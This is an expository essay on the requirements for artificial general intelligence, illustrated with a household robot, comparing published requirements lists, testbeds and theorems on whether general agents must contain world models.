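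An ordinary adult falls short of several standards modelled on people. Most adults are unskilled at most specialised tasks, so they would be rated Emerging on those tasks in the grid. They would also score below 100% on the ten abilities, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that score for someone who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus. In DeepMind's framework, an adult from the sample would probably be below the median in at least one faculty. Legg's minimal AGI fits an ordinary adult best, because it requires only what most people typically do.

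## What a realistic basic model must handle

One way to decide what to build into a general system is to derive its requirements from the environment in which it will work. In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) listed eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents. From these they derived twelve requirements for a system's architecture, meaning the arrangement of memory, learning and control it uses for every task. They hypothesized that the twelve are necessary for human-level intelligence, but not yet sufficient.

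In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) complain that most published lists of such requirements rest on researchers' intuitions. They instead started from a real job, air traffic control, and asked what it demands. People do this job, so a system that could learn anything a person can would have to meet the same demands.

Many of these demands also arise in a home. Suppose a family gets a household robot with wheels, an arm, a camera and an ordinary-sized on-board computer. Its makers have never seen this home, and the family wants help with whatever comes up.

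### A partial and noisy view

The camera shows one side of one room. It can't show what is in the cupboards or whether the kettle is hot. Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019), in *ToyArchitecture*, a design from the company GoodAI, describe this situation with two equations:

rate of change of x = f(x, u) + w

o = g(x, u) + z

Here x is the true state of the home, u is whatever acts on it, o is what the sensors report, and w and z are random disturbances. The robot receives only o and has to estimate x.

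A robot without memory could open a cupboard, find no plates, close it, and open it again, because the closed door looks just as it did before. Software agents have a milder version of this problem. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes web-browsing agents that see only the current tab or part of a page and have to combine everything they have seen so far to work out the state of the whole site.

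Memory alone doesn't deal with noise. Suppose the robot is heading for a glass door and has no idea whether it is open. Its distance sensor reports a clear path 90% of the time when the door is open and, because glass is hard to detect, 30% of the time when it is closed. The sensor now reports a clear path. The rule for updating a belief is to multiply the old probability of each state by the chance of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The probability that the door is closed is therefore

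(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

A robot that treats every reading as certain would drive on and hit the door one time in four. One that keeps graded beliefs can slow down and check again, and a second clear reading would reduce the probability of hitting the door to 0.1 if the two readings' errors are independent. The same reflection may fool the sensor twice from the same spot, so the robot should check from another angle. It therefore sometimes needs to act just to get better information.

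*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture for controlling machines such as robots and power grids. AERA represents graded belief by storing each fact with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and the period for which the fact is expected to hold. For example, "The milk is in the fridge" might be quite certain for an hour but doubtful by the next morning.

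### A home that changes

A realistic basic model must handle an environment that changes after training. A family might move the plates, buy a dog or have a child who learns to open doors. A household robot that stopped learning at the factory would keep looking for the plates on the old shelf, however good its original training was. Nivel and colleagues therefore require continual learning in real time, including relearning skills that no longer suit the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a theorem to argue that some learning during use will be necessary.

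More training in advance would reduce the need to learn after deployment but couldn't remove it. A robot trained on a million homes might handle any ordinary dishwasher, but no training set can include where a particular family will put its spare key next week.

New learning must also leave useful old learning intact. Bieger and Thórisson note that the deep neural networks of 2018 forgot the first task when they learned tasks one after another. A robot with this fault might lose its ability to load the dishwasher when it learns to walk the dog.

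No learner can keep up with unlimited change. Vítků and colleagues assume that the rules of the environment are either stable or change slowly enough for the system to adapt. Suppose the robot sees the scissors once a day and needs five sightings to learn where they are kept. If the family moves them once a month, the robot will be right most of the time. If the family moves them every day, the robot can't learn exactly where they are, but it can still learn that they usually end up in one of three rooms.

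Bieger and Thórisson distinguish changes a system has to discover from changes people can tell it about. If a guest has a nut allergy, the family should be able to say so once and have the robot change its cooking immediately. A robot that needed retraining first, or learned only from its own mistakes, would be dangerous.

### Limited computing and deadlines

Suppose the robot has ten things to put away and compares every possible order. There are about 3.6 million orders, so a computer that checks a million a second needs about four seconds. With 15 things, it needs about 15 days. The robot has to start with a reasonable plan and improve it if there is time, so that it has a usable plan whenever it must stop planning.

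A realistic basic model also has to choose what to think about. AERA divides its reasoning into many small jobs and ranks them by urgency and expected value. When computing power runs short, it postpones or drops the lowest-ranked jobs. Without this kind of attention, a robot might spend as much computation on the wallpaper as on a smoking pan. Nivel and colleagues adopt Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, so they expect the system's best effort rather than optimal performance.

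Regularities in the world make this selection easier. Vítků and colleagues assume that an event mostly affects what is near it, and that the information two observations share falls off as a power of the time between them:

I(o(t); o(t + Δ)) ∝ Δ^(−c)

where I is the shared information, Δ is the time between the observations and c is a positive constant. If c is 1, doubling the gap halves the shared information. Their design therefore uses many small units, each of which models a limited part of the input, with higher units covering larger areas and longer periods.

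*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) points out that, when planning, people ignore details that don't matter to the task and group small movements into larger actions. A robot can plan to clear the table without planning every turn of its wrist.

These measures are not enough, because the home keeps changing while the robot thinks. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels a metre during two seconds of thought, and a toddler may be in the way. It has to respond fast enough for the hazards around it. Nivel and colleagues conclude that learning, planning and attention have to run at the same time, since a system can't stop predicting events while it plans its next move. They also allow ready-made subsystems for well-defined jobs, so a simple circuit could stop the wheels on contact without involving the rest of the system.

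### Goals that arrive after construction

The makers of a household robot may have intended it to clean floors and wash dishes, but then the family's grandmother breaks her hip, and the family wants the robot to bring her medicines and keep her company. A robot that can pursue only the goals its makers programmed can't represent these requests.

The first requirement listed in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent. The list is adapted from one by Laird and Wray, which called for a "fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues instead let the agent change its own structure, even dramatically, as long as the programmer doesn't have to do it. Their negative example is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy. Moving its technology to insurance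 or call-centre work would have required substantial reprogramming, which they compare to needing brain surgery for every new sort of task.

The robot needs ways to receive new goals, such as language or demonstrations, and a way to rank them. Nivel and colleagues require a system to handle goals and constraints with different priorities, so that it can stop dusting when the grandmother falls. Their system, AERA, can rewrite much of itself, but not the part that manages its motivations, because it might then remove the constraints its designers imposed. A household robot could accept almost any new job while keeping a fixed rule against leaving the gas on.

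### Problems that nobody has defined

The family now asks the robot to get the house ready for the grandmother, who leaves hospital on Friday. This could mean removing rugs, moving a bed downstairs or buying food she likes. A robot that can only carry out defined tasks will wait for a list, or it may choose a goal that is easy to measure, such as shiny floors, and make the floors slippery.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls such problems ill-structured. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a known starting state, a goal, a set of permitted moves and a test for success. Much of the work on an ill-structured problem is deciding what the problem is, and Roitblat argues that people have done this part for AI systems. He lists 17 human contributions to generative AI, including the training data, the number of network layers,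 the choice of problems and the prompt. The only machine contribution he lists is adjusting parameters during training.

A better measure of generality than this count is how much new human work each new problem requires. By that measure, choosing the problem and writing a careful prompt count against a system's generality, but designing its network once does not. People don't choose the layers of their own brains either, and we don't consider them less general for it.

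Roitblat also describes insight problems, which become easy only after the solver represents them differently. In his example, two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements takes a very long time, but the solver can instead consider the squares' colours. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

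He wrote in 2025 that current models could not solve insight problems with no known answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's later solution of the cycle double cover conjecture shows this is wrong. His point about framing still holds, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely and knew what would count as a proof.

### Where the lists agree and differ

In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) give another list, which they wrote to support their own design. The table compares four lists with the demands of the home. The R and C numbers come from the original lists.

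| Demand | Nivel and colleagues | Adams and colleagues | Vítků and colleagues | Voss and Jovanović |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, noisy view | Uncertain and inconsistent knowledge (R8) | Beliefs independent of current perception (R6) | Hidden states and noise | Noisy, incomplete or wrong data |
| Change | Continual learning (R4) | Incremental, online learning (R11) | Slow change only | Lifelong, adaptive learning |
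| Finite computing | Attention (R6), abstraction (R9) | Limited resources (C7) | Hierarchy and local processing | Selective attention |
| Deadlines | Real-time learning and planning (R4, R5) | Bounded deliberation (R9) | Not listed | Real-time operation |
| New goals | Priorities (R1), task independence (R3) | No reprogramming (R0) | Goal-directed planning | Learning from instructions |
| Undefined problems | Partly, through self-made sub-goals (R1) | Not explicit | Not listed | Not explicit |

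The lists are very similar on the first three demands, although their authors favour very different designs. The lists cover undefined problems only briefly, perhaps because engineers know how to build a memory but have no standard method for framing a problem.

Three of the lists also require some form of self-knowledge. Nivel and colleagues want a system to model itself (R7), Adams and colleagues require "meta-cognitive knowledge" (R8), and Voss and Jovanović include control over one's own thinking. A home robot needs self-knowledge too, because it can't tell when to ask for help if it doesn't know how much it can lift or how often it mistakes salt for sugar.

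The two groups differ most on built-in knowledge. Nivel and colleagues start AERA from a small "seed" of code and let it learn the rest. Vítků and colleagues want to build in as much knowledge of the environment as possible, provided it doesn't narrow the range of problems the system can handle. They say they are not aiming for generality in every hypothetical universe. This is sensible for a household robot. Assuming that objects persist and fall when dropped helps the robot a lot and still lets it work in any real home.

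Nivel and colleagues tested their principles on a prototype called S1, which learned to hold an interview by watching people. In the first experiment, it watched one of its developers tell another where to put coloured cubes and spheres. The seed included four commands (move the hand, grab, release and point) and models of their effects. After about two and a half minutes and 17 turns of dialogue, S1 could take either role without errors. S1 had learned what the word "it" refers to and that pointing goes with the word "there".

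The second experiment was about recycling bottles, cans and other objects. It used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. S1 learned both roles after about 20 hours of observation and again made no mistakes in its later performance.

This is good evidence that one system can learn and act in real time from a small seed. It is weaker evidence for task independence, because both experiments used tabletop interviews. The people also tried to avoid mistakes, and the speech recogniser could output only the 100 permitted words. A real kitchen with two children talking at once would have been a much harder test.

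### Twelve tests of signal prediction

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts at a much lower level. He hypothesizes that any system capable of human-level general intelligence must meet twelve requirements about learning to predict signals whose meaning is initially unknown. Each input consists of ten bits that are on or off. The system predicts the next input, receives the actual one and updates itself. It has learned a repeating sequence when it can reproduce a whole cycle using its own predictions as input.

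There are 2^70 possible sequences of seven inputs. Šprogar mostly uses repeating sequences in which no bit is on twice in a row, which leaves about 2^49, still far too many to memorise. His testbed, a free C++ program first released in April 2025, has one test for each requirement. They include the following:

- **Time scales (requirement 7):** One bit comes on every seventh step, with silence in between. After learning this rhythm, the system must learn a version with eight steps, so it has to keep track of how long the silence has lasted.
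- **Trace (3):** Two copies start with histories that differ by one input and then receive the same long series of inputs. They must still differ in at least one later prediction.
- **Saturation (6):** The system learns random seven-step sequences until it meets one that it can't learn but a fresh copy can. It must then still be able to learn a two-step sequence.
- **Noise (10):** The system learns a sequence, then sees it with one bit of the last input flipped. Over 20 such sequences, it must predict what comes next more often than a copy that never learned them.
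- **Generalisation (11):** The system learns three patterns that move one place to the right at each step and then disappear. It then sees a new pattern, 0001001000, and must predict 0000100100. An untrained copy must fail.
- **Response time (12):** After a long history, the system must process a batch of inputs in less than twice the time a fresh copy needs.

The program repeats each test with random inputs 5,000 times, and a single failure is enough to fail the system.

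Some of these tests, such as those involving noise and a changing rhythm, are simplified versions of what the household robot faces, while others resemble it less. The formal requirement on response time is only that some fixed limit exists, so a robot that always answered within an hour could meet it. The tests also involve no actions or goals, so they can't show whether a system can do anything useful with its predictions.

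Šprogar states that the requirements are necessary but not sufficient, and that passing the tests doesn't prove a system meets them. He showed this by building a learner from a small neural network, statistics about which bits follow which, a switch between the two, and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts. After he tuned it against its failures, it passed all twelve tests, although he says it is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. A pass therefore counts only if the builders didn't know the tests, and he knows of no such pass. A simpler network that learned from each input as it arrived did not generalise the shift. After a long random history, it could lose the ability to learn two-step sequences unless he limited its learning rate and weights.

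Šprogar's proposed test of his hypothesis contains a logical mistake. He writes that a non-intelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute the hypothesis. Such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient, which he already accepts. A generally intelligent system that lacked one of the requirements would refute the claim that they are necessary. The testbed can't settle whether they are necessary, because it doesn't establish whether a system is generally intelligent.

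### Necessary features and merely human ones

Many proposed requirements come from studying people. Humanity is the only known example of general intelligence, so researchers can easily mistake human peculiarities for features every general system needs. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi counts a feature as necessary only if a system without it would fall short of this definition in "some non-trivial class of domains".

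That is the right kind of question, but the criterion is too easy to satisfy. A person without a sense of smell can't judge perfume by sniffing it, so smell would qualify if perfumery is a non-trivial domain. But a chemical sensor might do the same job. The criterion needs to distinguish the problem a system must solve from the human way of solving it.

Bakshi also requires support from at least two independent fields and arrives at 23 constraints, including embodiment, emotion and the ability to form one's own goals. Three of the four fields used, anthropology, law and economics, mostly study people, so agreement among them doesn't solve the problem of having only one example. For instance, Bakshi argues that a system whose symbols have no connection to the shared world could not be a witness or a party to a contract. That may be true, but it concerns what courts need from a participant,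 and a system that doesn't meet those needs might still learn a great many things.

Voss and Jovanović argue that a powerful mind can manage with very limited senses or dexterity, citing Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, and Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move. Their examples show that people can reason at a high level despite such limits, but not that a mind could develop without a body, since Keller learned through touch and Hawking grew up able to move normally.

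Several requirements fail these checks:

- Šprogar's fifth requirement says that a system must be unable to learn any sequence in which a bit is on twice in a row. It copies the short pause that a neuron needs after firing. A system that could also learn that a lamp stays on would be more capable, but it would violate the requirement.
- His first requirement is that a system start without knowledge of its environment. This keeps designers from building in the answers, but prior knowledge doesn't make a system less general if it can still learn everything else.
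- His third requirement, that every input leave a permanent trace, would need unlimited memory, as he acknowledges. No realistic model can meet it literally, and AERA deliberately deletes models it hasn't used for a long time.
- Bieger and Thórisson require a system to express what it has learned in a form people can read. Human air traffic controllers can explain some of their decisions, but nobody can read the skills in their brains. Readable knowledge may be essential for trust in a control tower without being essential for general intelligence.

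Šprogar requires determinism, meaning that two copies of a system with exactly the same history must be in the same state. Nivel and colleagues call their systems essentially non-deterministic, but they mean that a system may act differently when a situation recurs because it has learned something in the meantime. A system could satisfy both descriptions, so the disagreement is partly a misunderstanding. However, Šprogar's requirement would also exclude a robot that sometimes chose at random which room to search first, and there is no obvious reason why such a robot would be less general.

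The requirements that come from working in a home are better justified because they don't depend on the robot's internal design. Any system that can't see into closed cupboards has to remember what it found there, whether it stores this in neurons, files or numbers. It is less clear that the robot needs final goals of its own. It must work out what the family wants and set sub-goals, but it could do everything they ask without any other goals.

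### What language-model agents can do in 2026

Training gives current models much of what they need to accept new goals. A user can describe a task in ordinary words without reprogramming the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, plays unfamiliar games, operates a computer and carries out jobs by typed command, though it is still unreliable at the last two.

Memory during a task depends heavily on the harness, as Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. The more successful harness condensed a long history, which is a basic form of attention because the system has to decide what to leave out. Condensing can also lose information that matters later, which is why Šprogar expects language models to have trouble with his trace requirement.

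Lasting learning is still the clearest gap. Voss and Jovanović objected in 2023 that a language model's internal representations don't change while people use it, and this remains true of Astra. They also gave three systems 419 simple facts and then asked each 737 questions. Their own system, Aigo, scored 88.89%, Claude 2 35.33% and GPT-4 less than 1%. The test suited Aigo's design and the other two models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. A good harness can now store such facts in files. A note that the plates are on the top shelf would work well for the household robot. The skill of carrying a full tray over an uneven doorstep is much harder to write down, and a robot that couldn't keep such skills would have to relearn them each time.

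*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests how agents that work by typed command respond when something new in their environment requires them to adapt. A judge rates each change from 1 to 5 on how plausible it is in practice, and separately on how faithfully the test reproduces it. These ratings matter because an agent's failure on a contrived change would be weak evidence of how it would handle a real one.

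The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show whether a model can meet deadlines. The games stand still until the player acts, so a model could think for ten minutes before each move and still get full marks. A robot near a toddler could not wait that long to act, so its builders would need a faster control system alongside the language model.

The evidence on whether AI systems can frame problems for themselves is mixed. Astra nearly always works out the goal of the games without being told. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in April 2026 that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Astra's later success in games designed not to rely on language or outside knowledge counts against the first condition. It doesn't test the second, because a game level ends when the player wins, which signals success. The robot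 gets no such signal when it prepares the house for the grandmother. It would have to ask her, or watch how she manages, and then revise its idea of what the job was.

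## Whether a general agent must have a model of its world

A household robot carrying a bowl of soup could predict how each movement will affect the bowl and choose a safe one, or it could use good habits learned in training, without predicting anything. Its designer has to decide whether to build in a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. If every sufficiently general agent acquires one anyway, the designer may be able to rely on training to produce it.

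People use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that it is applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu adds that even a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, can be regarded as containing an implicit model. An explicit world model is a component that engineers can query separately, by giving it a situation and an action and getting back a prediction. An implicit world model is information about how the world works, held in a system that has no such component.

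### The case for building one in

Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, nevertheless takes people and animals as his guide to how machines should learn. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent with six modules:

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a proposed series of actions.
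- The cost module gives each state a number for discomfort. One part of it is fixed and contains the basic drives, while a trainable part predicts future discomfort.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

For a difficult task, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module adds up the predicted discomfort. The actor revises the series until the total is low, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. For familiar tasks, a policy goes directly from perception to action without using the world model. The agent can train such policies to imitate its own planned actions. These policies are useful because the agent has only one world model and can plan only one complex task at a time.

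LeCun's main argument for world models is that they make learning faster. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the driving systems of 2022 had gone through millions of simulated trials and were still less reliable. The teenager already knows enough physics to expect a skid from taking a bend too fast. A system that learns only from rewards has to skid many times, and each attempt gives it little information because a reward is a single number. Predicting what will happen next provides far more feedback, even when the system is only watching. The predictions don't need to include every detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver who must anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees.

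This is a good argument that a world model saves experience, but it doesn't show that a general agent needs a separate one. The design is also incomplete because LeCun doesn't specify how the configurator, which he therefore calls its most mysterious part, would break a complex task into sub-goals. He also thought it essentially impossible to give a large language model a new goal on the fly, but users of language-model agents now do this routinely.

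### The case for leaving it out

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps looking at its surroundings can react to what happens without having to predict it. As *General agents contain world models* recounts, engineers have since built model-free agents that handle a wide range of tasks. Training directly adjusts how these agents choose actions, using rewards or demonstrations. The approach is appealing partly because accurate models of real environments are very hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a bad model will make bad plans.

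The two camps are closer than they look because, as Zhu points out, a policy and a world model can be two uses of one predictor. A network can be trained to predict the next item in records that alternate between observations and actions. It learns how to act by predicting the actions, and what those actions lead to by predicting the observations. Similarly, a language model that learns to continue "she dropped the glass and" is learning about consequences. Such a system can also make an explicit model when it needs one, as GPT-6 Astra did for the moving patrols in its maze game.

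### What the 2025 theorem assumes

*General agents contain world models*, a paper by four researchers at Google DeepMind, proves that an agent cannot be general without acquiring this information, for a particular kind of environment and a particular meaning of "general".

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability p that never changes. The world model in the theorem is an estimate of all these probabilities.

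The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. This goal has a depth of three because it has three sub-goals. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning either room first.

The agent counts as general if it does reasonably well on every goal up to depth n, compared with the best possible agent:

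P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This is the regret bound, and δ is the failure rate it allows. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can put goals to the agent and observe its choices can then calculate an estimate p̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

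|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 for goals of depth 21 and 0.05 for depth 201. Agents that manage longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.01, the bound at depth 201 is 0.011, which is larger than p itself, so a very capable agent might contain no information about an accident that happens one time in a hundred.

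### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof is a recipe for extracting p. Take a sticky door with two states, open and closed. Pushing the closed door opens it 70% of the time, pulling the open door always closes it, and nothing else has any effect. The door starts open. An outsider who doesn't know the 70% can find it roughly as follows:

1. Choose a number of attempts, here ten, and a threshold k.
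2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can push first and then make ten attempts to open the closed door, of which at most k succeed. Or it can pull first and then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.
3. Note only the first action, which shows which alternative the agent has chosen.
4. Start with a low k and raise it by one each time, until the first action changes from pull to push.
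5. If the change comes at k*, estimate p as (k* − ½) / 10.

The agent can't influence how many of the ten attempts succeed, and it can always make them all because there is no deadline. All it can do is choose the more likely alternative.

| Threshold k | At most k succeed | More than k succeed | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Pull |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Pull |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
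| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

The best possible agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 0.65. The first action adds one sub-goal, and each of the ten attempts adds two, the push and its result. The depth is therefore 21, and by the theorem, the error is at most 0.14.

A worse agent makes the switching point less certain. If δ is 0.5, the agent may pick the less likely alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It may then choose either alternative at thresholds 6 and 7, so it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More attempts make the estimate more precise.

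Goals with only one step are different. The same researchers proved that an agent can be optimal at producing outcomes on the next step even if we can't infer any bounds on the probabilities of those outcomes from its choices. If two buttons are equally likely to open a door, pressing either is optimal, whether the chance is 10% or 90%. Such an agent needs to rank its actions but not to know how likely they are to work.

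### Testing the recipe

The researchers tried a simplified version of the recipe in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and tested them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The table gives some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities.

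| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

With at most five possible outcomes, the average probability of each is at least 0.2, so an error of 0.155 is large and one of 0.031 is fairly small. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 hardly reduces the error, probably because what remains comes from the agent itself. Ten thousand steps allow about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over that many tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

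At every level of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's regret bound. The recipe still worked because they did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents also perform better on some goals than others.

However, these agents were model-based: they were designed to estimate the probabilities from their records and plan with the resulting model. Recovering that model is therefore not evidence that model-free agents acquire one. Studies of the internal workings of trained networks provide better evidence. In some, researchers found that a network represented the state of a game board although nobody had given it a model of the board, but representing the current board is less than having a model that predicts what a move will do. In others, they found signs of planning in model-free agents.

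### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem requires an agent that never chooses at random and can see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions. For a randomised agent and m attempts, which means goals of depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L / (3m) + 1 / m

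where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ). With p = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, this comes to 0.08, compared with 0.05 under the original bound. The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between the two alternatives would succeed half the time, which is enough to meet a bound with δ = 0.5, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

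The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when all states look the same to it. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent can wander at random until it happens to have made all its attempts. This works as well as any other method, so the agent needs information about the door only for its first choice.

The result depends on defining goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can be optimal with no information about the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open what one could recover in less extreme cases, and suggests that penalising slow agents might make the theorem false. A household robot judges its success through its sensors and can't wander indefinitely, so it is closer to these open cases than to the one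 the proof covers.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent needn't be good at such complicated goals. The original goal lists as alternatives all 1,024 orders in which ten attempts can succeed or fail, but goals with only two alternatives are enough. Suppose the best possible agent can aim for either three openings of the sticky door in a row or a single failed attempt. It picks the three openings, which have a 34% chance against 30%. If the choice is instead between four openings in a row, which have a 24% chance, and a single failure, it picks the failure. These two choices show that p, the chance that the door opens, satisfies p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, which places it between about 0.68 and 0.72.

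For agents that don't randomise and have a δ below one half, the error of this method falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original general bound. For a perfect agent, the original method's error falls slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n. But the longer goals of this kind require the agent to choose well between two alternatives that are both practically impossible. The chance of opening the door 100 times in a row, for example, is about 3 in 10 million billion. A useful agent may never have had a reason to learn to make such choices.

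### Uneven agents and unfamiliar places

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent can keep its failure rate under a single bound for all goals. It proves that any imperfect agent that never randomises, and responds only to its goal and the current state, will exceed every such bound once goals are deep enough. This result is narrower than the claim, because it doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done. The agents it covers always do the same thing in the same state when given the same goal, so they can't push a closed door on one visit and pull it on the next.

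Their practical point is still sound, and the DeepMind experiment supports it, since its agents failed completely on some goals. Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, meaning one action in one state with one outcome. For each transition that passes, they can guarantee that the agent's choices imply an accurate probability. The check requires a good estimate of the true probability beforehand, so it is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning how an unknown world works.

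The demonstration used a maze with 625 states. The agent reached a key and a door by nearly the best route when they were placed at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. An agent can thus do well on some tasks with a model that is badly wrong about the rest of its world.

The theorem requires an agent that is competent from its first move, which is a more serious limitation if generality means learning. The recipe uses that move to estimate the probability of the sticky door, before the agent has touched the door. The simple learner would fail this test in a new maze because it has to explore first. The theorem therefore covers many goals in one familiar environment, but not the ability to learn how an unfamiliar one works.

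*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. For example, two homes might have front doors that look identical, but one opens inwards and the other outwards. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes the two homes when it reaches the door, but it doesn't need to know how often the door sticks. Yamin and colleagues prove that someone can also recover approximate local probabilities from the memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict the results of suitable one-step test goals.

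### What a basic model has to include

*General agents contain world models* concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right if it means that any general agent must learn how the world works, however it is trained. But model-free training could still produce a general agent, and that agent need not have a separate world model. For example, an agent could be just a huge table of goals and first moves. For the sticky door, the table has "pull" for thresholds up to 6 and "push" from 7 onwards. An outsider can calculate a probability of about 0.65 from those entries, although the table never predicts anything. The paper states that its theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the information to plan.

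The theorem also doesn't help much with choosing a design. It applies to agents that already meet the regret bound and doesn't identify a training method that would produce one. The researchers think it favours explicit models, because learning about the world is unavoidable and a separate model makes planning and inspection easier. These are real engineering advantages, but they don't follow from the theorem, and a single network that predicts both actions and observations might acquire the same information more efficiently.

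The theorem also assumes that the agent can always try again and that the rules stay the same. But a robot that drops a full tray can't make the broken plates whole again, and a family may replace the sticky door. The exact error bounds don't apply in these conditions, but a robot probably still needs some knowledge of consequences, because if it can't tell which plan is more likely to work, it will often pick the wrong one.

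A basic model therefore needs information about the results of its actions, at least in the situations that matter to its tasks, and this information must be accurate enough for the length of those tasks. In a home, it must also acquire and correct this information during use. It doesn't need an accurate model of everything, or a model of a particular home before it arrives. Ranking actions is enough for a system that only ever has to choose the best next step, as a thermostat does, but few people would call such a system general.

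An explicit model is most useful where mistakes do serious harm. A robot can use a simulation to test its plan for lifting the grandmother out of bed, instead of learning from attempts that might injure her. But such a model doesn't make a system general. The chess program can have a perfect explicit model of how every move changes the board and still be able to do nothing but play chess.

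## How early, limited versions are justified

Every first attempt at AGI will be limited, as every narrow program is, so a designer who calls a limited system a first version of AGI has to explain how it differs from a narrow program. Deep Blue was far better at chess than any early AGI prototype has been at anything, but it could do nothing else. The simple learner from the four test cases performs much worse, but it seems more like a first version because it has more range and might handle harder tasks if its builders gave it more memory, better senses and more experience.

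Handling a wide range of tasks is not enough to justify an early version, since a system may handle many easy tasks and still be impossible to extend to hard ones. People who plan to build AGI in stages therefore need reasons to expect that they can develop the later stages from the early ones.

### Reasons to start small

Later abilities may depend on earlier ones. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposes training a machine through levels like those of a video game, where success at one level requires the skills from the levels before. A machine that can search nearby, pick things up, find its way home and count to two can combine these skills to fetch one apple and two bananas when asked. Its teacher can then call the combination "prepare breakfast", and the machine can store and use it as a single skill.

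Rewarding a machine for each stage of a task could greatly reduce the number of tries it needs. Suppose a task takes 12 correct actions in a row, with four choices each time. If the machine gets a reward only at the end, it may have to try up to 4^12 sequences, or about 16.8 million. If a teacher rewards each third of the task separately, and the machine remembers what it has learned, it needs at most 3 × 4^4 = 768 tries. But much of this reduction comes from the teacher, who had to know where to divide the task.

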